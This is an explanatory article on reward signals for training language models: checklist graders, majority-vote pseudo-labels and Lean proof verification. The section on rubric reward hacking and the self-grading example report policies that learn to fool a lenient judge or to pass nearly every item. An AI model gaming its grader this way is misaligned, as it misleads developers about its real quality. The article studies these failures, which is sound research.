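GRPO is much better for someone who wants a single answer. NOPO keeps the policy's solutions varied, which helps when a later step can pick out the correct one. Avoiding false positives may explain only part of this variety. Xu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that penalizing failures preserves variety in general, and an existing method that gives failures more weight than passes came second on average for both models.

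Yang and colleagues made their computer-use judge stricter so that its passes would be safer to reinforce. NOPO instead leaves the verifier unchanged and stops reinforcing its passes.

### Checklists graded by a model

Many instructions combine requirements that no unit test covers, such as answering a medical question accurately and mentioning when to see a doctor. Developers can turn such an instruction into a checklist, or rubric, and have a language model grade each item. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes two ways to combine the grades. An all-or-nothing score is 1 only if the response meets every requirement, while partial credit is the share of requirements it meets.

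Each item is a necessary condition, as with unit tests, but the grader makes mistakes. If it passes a satisfied item 95% of the time, independently for each item, an all-pass rule accepts 0.95¹⁰ = 60% of fully correct responses with ten items and 36% with twenty. To accept 90% of them, the grader would have to pass each satisfied item about 99% of the time with ten items and 99.5% with twenty.

The next table adds the assumption that the grader wrongly passes an unmet item 20% of the time.

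| Items really met, out of ten | Chance of passing all ten | Average partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0.95 |
| 9 | 13% | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.6% | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.02% | 0.58 |

The all-pass rule rewards a complete response much more than one that misses a single item, but it gives almost no reward for progress from five items to seven. Partial credit rewards each additional item about equally, including the last. A majority rule would give almost no extra reward for the last item, because a response that misses one of ten would already pass more than 99% of the time.

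Longer checklists do not make the all-pass rule better at separating complete responses from near misses. In this example, a complete response is 4.75 times as likely to pass as one that misses a single item, however many items the checklist has.

### All-pass reward or partial credit

In *AdvancedIF* (2025), Yun He and colleagues compared the two rewards, using the same rubrics to train models to follow instructions. The all-or-nothing reward led to an overall score of 58.1, partial credit to 53.6, and an equal mixture to 55.7. The researchers suggest that the all-or-nothing reward pushes the model to meet every criterion, and that partial credit may add noise from the grader's errors on individual items. The all-or-nothing reward also matched how instruction-following benchmarks score responses, which probably helped it.

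In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) obtained large gains with partial credit, but they compared it with a single yes-or-no verdict on the whole response. They trained Command R7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on 56,339 prompts that contained requirements such as length limits and forbidden words. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist for each prompt, usually with five to eight items. An open model, either gpt-oss-20b or gpt-oss-120b, then graded each item, and the reward was the share of items the response passed.

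The researchers tested the policies on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check exactly. The untrained policy scored 73.9%.

| Source of the reward | Smaller grader | Larger grader |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checklist items passed | 84.2% | 85.0% |
| One verdict on the whole response | 80.8% | 85.6% |

Training with exact rule-based checks reached 88.9%. The checklist helped with the weaker grader but made little difference with the stronger one. Dash and colleagues reported the best run from several learning rates for each setting, so a gap of half a point means little.

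The graders' error rates explain why the checklist helped. When the smaller grader judged responses as a whole, it passed 48% of complete responses and 34% of incomplete ones. When it judged requirements separately, it passed 87% of satisfied requirements and 28% of unmet ones.

Dash and colleagues did not train with an all-pass rule over the same items. If errors were independent at these rates, requiring all six items to pass would accept about 44% of complete responses and 14% of those that miss one item. This rule would reject about as many complete responses as the single verdict did, but would probably accept fewer incomplete ones.

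Partial credit lets incomplete responses earn a reward. In one of their examples, the response has to mention Paris, avoid the word "travel" and consist of three bullet points. Meeting two of these requirements earns 2/3, although a strict rule would give 0. Dash and colleagues call this difference the relaxation gap:

relaxation gap = share of requirements met − strict score (1 if all are met, otherwise 0)

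They prove that adding checklist items can make the reward less noisy but can't remove the bias caused by a large gap. GRPO can amplify the bias. If one response in a group of eight meets two of the three requirements and the other seven meet one, the standard formula gives the best response an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had met all three. This teaches the policy something useful early in training, but it also reinforces whatever the response got wrong.

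A compromise is to give full reward to complete responses and reduced credit to the rest. If incomplete responses earn half the fraction of items they pass, nine items out of ten earn 0.45 and all ten earn 1. Dash and colleagues used this approach when the policy graded its own responses. In an earlier run without safeguards, the policy's score had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1% as it learned to answer "yes" to almost every item. Splitting the judgment into items did not protect against a grader that became more lenient during training.

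Checklist quality also mattered. After 200 steps with the smaller grader, policies scored 75.1% when trained on checklists written by the untrained policy, 82.4% with DeepSeek-R1's checklists, and 85.9% with the true requirements. An irrelevant item, such as whether the response is engaging, does limited damage under partial credit because it determines only a small part of the reward, but under an all-pass rule it can make a correct response fail, as a defective unit test can.

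### Rubric items that a policy learns to pass wrongly

Partial credit also lets a policy gain reward by fooling the grader on one item at a time. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with a reward equal to the weighted share of rubric items that a single judge passed. They used GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and gpt-oss-120b as the strong one. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 used the same rubrics to grade the policy's answers to 300 test questions.

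The researchers looked at newly credited items, which the training judge passed at one checkpoint but had not passed at the one before. They counted the credit as incorrect if all three panel members rejected the item:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited items that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited items

With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend.

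These figures do not mean that 65% of the reward was false, because the calculation excludes items that the policy reliably satisfies, which are credited at every checkpoint. Items on which the judge wavers can re-enter the calculation repeatedly, so the rate may rise partly because the policy has run out of items it can really learn. But results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark not used in training, also point to real harm. The policy trained with the weak judge improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of that gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

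Mahmoud and colleagues describe the exploitation rate as a lower bound because an item counts as incorrect only if all three panel members reject it, which is in effect a 1-of-3 rule for passing. If each member independently recognized 90% of unmet items, all three would reject only 73% of them, whereas a majority would reject 97%. Requiring unanimous rejection can never give a higher rate than requiring a majority.

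It is a lower bound on the true error rate only if the panel seldom rejects satisfied items unanimously. Comparison with human experts' verdicts on medical answers offers some reassurance about this. Unanimous rejection scored 80.5 on macro-F1, which weights passes and failures equally. The three members scored 79.7 to 80.9 individually, so the panel gained little from combining them, probably because their errors overlapped.

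In about a third of the 53,447 incorrect credits, the item required two things and the judge passed a response that had only one. Splitting such items would make each easier to grade, but the longer checklist would make an all-pass rule reject more correct responses.

Using a stronger judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% for avoiding errors or other faults. Judges using the rubric preferred the medical policy trained with the strong judge over the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The judges without the rubric rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate and much less concise. Requiring every item in the same rubric to pass would not penalize an inaccurate claim either, unless an item covered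 it.

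## A majority answer that a proof checker must confirm

When a mathematics problem has no unit tests, checklist or answer key, a training program can use the policy's own most common answer as the label. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on benchmark problems without their answers. The policy wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer became the label, even if fewer than half of the solutions gave it. They then used GRPO to train the policy on 32 of the solutions, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise.

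In early results, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and became more accurate than its own majority vote had been before training. Gupta and Joshi warn that these problems may have been in the model's original training data, so part of the gain is uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B gained less, rising from 4.6% to 10.0%, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero.

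### Votes from a single model

Using one policy's samples as voters is an extreme case of correlated errors. The samples are drawn separately but from the same distribution, so if the policy's most likely answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes a wrong label more likely.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this problem from bad luck in sampling. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and each sample is correct with probability r. The chance that the majority of m samples differs from the policy's most likely answer is at most

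exp(−2 · m · (r − 1/2)²)

This chance shrinks quickly as m grows. But if r is 40%, more samples make the label wrong more often, from 60% of the time with one sample to 68% with five and about 95% with 65.

### Why most rewards were right at first

At the start of one of Zuo and colleagues' runs, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Gupta and Joshi explain that wrong answers rarely match a wrong label. If the label is 12 and the true answer is 7, an output that answers 9 still correctly gets a reward of 0. On problems with wrong labels, only about 13% of outputs got the wrong reward (8% divided by 63%), because the policy's answers were so scattered that even the most common one was rare.

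The 92% overstates the quality of the rewards, because most of the correct rewards were zeros. On a problem with a wrong label, every output that passes is wrong and every correct output fails, so J is negative. GRPO also gives a rare pass a large advantage. Wrong labels on different problems have little in common, which probably limited the harm. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a policy on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, and its accuracy on other competition problems still improved.

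### How a wrong answer takes over

Once training has concentrated the policy's outputs, its answers may no longer be scattered enough to keep a wrong majority from being reinforced. Suppose five of eight samples share a wrong answer and get a reward of 1, while the other three get 0. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each of the five gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each of the other three about −1.29. If one of those three is correct, training makes it less likely. When seven samples share the wrong answer, the remaining one gets an advantage of about −2.65. When all eight agree, the group provides no training signal.

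He and colleagues call this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for one round of rewards satisfies

new odds of the majority answer = old odds · e^(1/β)

A real training step only makes the policy more likely to give the majority answer. But if the majority answer stays the same, repeated steps lead to a policy that always gives it, whether or not it is correct.

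He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems. At first the model did as well as a policy trained on the true answers. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run, the share of correct rewards then fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings the researchers found, training collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps.

In runs of 600 steps, policies collapsed when trained on 512 or more problems but not when trained on 128 or fewer. He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set changes the policy's behavior only on the problems in that set. This may help explain the early success on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

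Average accuracy can hide the harm done by majority-vote training. Gupta and Joshi cite results for three models that, after this training, lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, though average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

### Requiring a proof of the majority answer

*JURY-RL* keeps the vote but rewards the majority answer only if a program can verify a formal proof of it. The proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For each problem, training works as follows:

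1. The policy writes eight solutions, and the program picks the most common final answer.
2. A translation model writes up to eight versions of a Lean statement that the problem has this answer.
3. A second model compares the Lean statements with the original problem, and the program selects one that it approves.
4. A third model attempts to prove the statement, up to 16 times, and Lean checks each attempt. The search stops at the first valid proof.
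5. If there is a valid proof, every solution with the majority answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. If there is none, the program uses a fallback reward.

The proof concerns only the answer, so a solution that reaches it through faulty reasoning still gets the full reward.

The translation can also introduce errors, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Suppose a problem asks how many positive divisors 12 has, and the majority answer is 5. The correct answer is 6, so a faithful translation of the problem with the answer 5 has no proof. But if the translation counts only divisors greater than 1, the answer 5 becomes provable and earns a reward.

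On MATH-500, about one in eight of the statements that the second model approved did not match the original problem. Overall, 84.5% of the answers that the pipeline accepted were correct, and it accepted 88.0% of correct answers. A 72-billion-parameter judge accepted more of the correct answers (96.1%), but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were correct.

At the start of training with Qwen2.5-7B, 50.9% of majority answers were correct, and the pipeline found proofs for 53.0% of all majority answers. If its precision was 84.5% at that point, it accepted about 17% of the wrong majority answers. Proof checking is therefore much less reliable in this setting than Lean itself, though it still has a J of about 0.71.

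### Why one successful proof is enough

One successful proof in 16 attempts is enough to confirm an answer, which is the opposite of requiring unanimity. This rule makes sense because a failed attempt is little evidence that the answer is wrong. The pipeline accepted about 30% of correct answers with one attempt and nearly 90% with 16. If each attempt succeeded independently 30% of the time, a majority rule over 16 attempts would accept less than 3% of correct answers and a unanimity rule almost none.

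A 1-of-16 rule would accept 99.7% if the attempts were independent. The actual figure was lower, so the proving model must have failed repeatedly on the same statements.

A single objection was the informative verdict from judges of written proofs, but with a proof checker it is a single success, because no number of attempts can prove a false statement. More attempts produce more proofs of mistranslated statements, but also more proofs of correct answers, and precision stayed near 85% as attempts increased.

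A stricter rule would make more sense for the translation, where the false positives arise. For example, a developer could require proofs of two separately written statements instead of the one that *JURY-RL* relies on.

The trained policies reached similar accuracy whether the pipeline made one attempt or 16. Checking the two or three most common answers instead of only the most common one didn't help either. In roughly 80% of the groups whose majority answer was wrong, none of the answers were correct.

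Proof checking initially added about 200 seconds to a training step that otherwise took 100, while the judge added 80. The time added by proof checking falls during training because the program stores its results and the policy's answers start to repeat.

### What to reward when there is no proof

At the start of training, 47% of groups had no proof, and the share was still 29% after 400 steps, so the fallback reward for these groups matters a lot. One option is to reward the majority answer anyway. Another is to give every output 0, which leaves the group without a learning signal.

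The researchers designed a third option, called ResZero, that favors the more popular of the remaining answers. Let α be the share of outputs that give the majority answer. For each of the other outputs, let z be the share of its fellow minority outputs that give the same answer, and let z̄ be the average of z over the minority. The rewards are

output with the majority answer: −c · α · (1 − α)

any other output: α · (z − z̄) + c · α²

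The constant c sets the penalty on the majority answer and was 0.01 in the main experiments. The rewards in each group add up to zero.

Take the earlier group of eight, in which five outputs share an answer, and suppose that two of the others agree and the last stands alone. The fallbacks give these advantages:

| Fallback | Five with the majority answer | Two that agree | One alone |
|---|---|---|---|
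| Reward the majority | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Zero for all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ResZero | −0.03 | +1.20 | −2.26 |

In this group, ResZero barely penalizes the majority. It mainly promotes the second most common answer, and if the lone answer is correct, ResZero suppresses it even more than a majority reward would. But if the three minority answers all differ, or all agree, the small penalty is the only difference between the rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation then enlarges that difference, so the majority outputs get −0.77 and the others get +1.29, the same values as under a majority reward but with the signs reversed.

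Moving away from an unproved majority answer is usually justified, since the figures for the start of training imply that about 87% of these answers were wrong. Moving toward the runner-up is harder to justify, because most groups with an unproved majority answer contain no correct answer. ResZero's benefit probably comes mainly from keeping the policy's answers varied. When the researchers set c to zero, the number of different answers per problem fell sharply during training.

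### Results against true answers

The researchers trained three models on 7,500 competition problems and averaged their scores over nine benchmarks, including some for code and general knowledge.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| True answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Majority answer | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
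| Language-model judge | 33.98 | 30.88 | 41.61 |
| Proof, otherwise ResZero | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Proof, otherwise zero | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Proof, otherwise a random answer | 30.14 | 27.80 | 37.03 |
| Proof, otherwise majority | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |

The policies trained with ResZero did about as well as those trained on true answers, without using an answer key. But they depended on three 32-billion-parameter models, all much larger than the policies, to translate and prove the answers.

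The last row of the table is a reason to doubt the smaller differences. In that row, the majority answer is rewarded whether or not there is a proof, which by the published formulas is the same reward as plain majority voting. Yet the scores were 4.4 points lower for Qwen3-1.7B and 7.3 points lower for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers attribute the drop to reinforcing unproved answers, but plain majority voting reinforces them equally. Either results vary widely between training runs or the set-ups differed in some other way. ResZero's average lead of 1.3 points over the zero fallback is therefore weak evidence that it is better, although it led with all three models.

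### A weak verifier as a vote weight

A verifier can also influence which answer becomes the label, without deciding alone whether to reward it. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, had a small model write a Python program to recompute the answer to each problem. A sample counted as verified if the program's output matched its answer. Each verified sample then got ω votes instead of one:

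votes for an answer = unverified samples + ω · verified samples

With ω = 1, this is plain majority voting. A very large ω approaches a hard filter, which counts only verified samples. Two groups of eight show the difference, with the votes for the correct answer first:

| Samples | Plain majority | ω = 5 | Hard filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct (two verified), five wrong (none verified) | 3–5, wrong label | 11–5, correct label | 2–0, correct label |
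| Seven correct (none verified), one wrong (verified) | 7–1, correct label | 7–5, correct label | 0–1, wrong label |

The verifier's precision was only 25% to 39%, and it rejected roughly half of the correct samples. Even so, weighted voting beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest relative gain was on AIME 2024, where weighted voting raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 15.8% to 20.8%. Many of the other gains were smaller than the variation between runs. Weights between 2 and 10 all improved accuracy, but the hard filter lowered it.

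This precision is low partly because few of the samples were correct to begin with. The verifier's published error figures imply that about 13% to 20% were correct, and that passing the check multiplied a sample's odds of being correct by between two and three. A check of that strength can improve a vote but is too weak to overrule it. The proof pipeline in *JURY-RL* multiplied the odds by about five, and its precision was much higher partly because it checked majority answers, about half of which were already correct.

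Even a soft weight needs a verifier that actually checks the answer. Liao and colleagues got worse results with a verifier of half a billion parameters than with plain majority voting. The small model often copied the answer from the policy's solution into a program that only printed it, instead of recomputing it.
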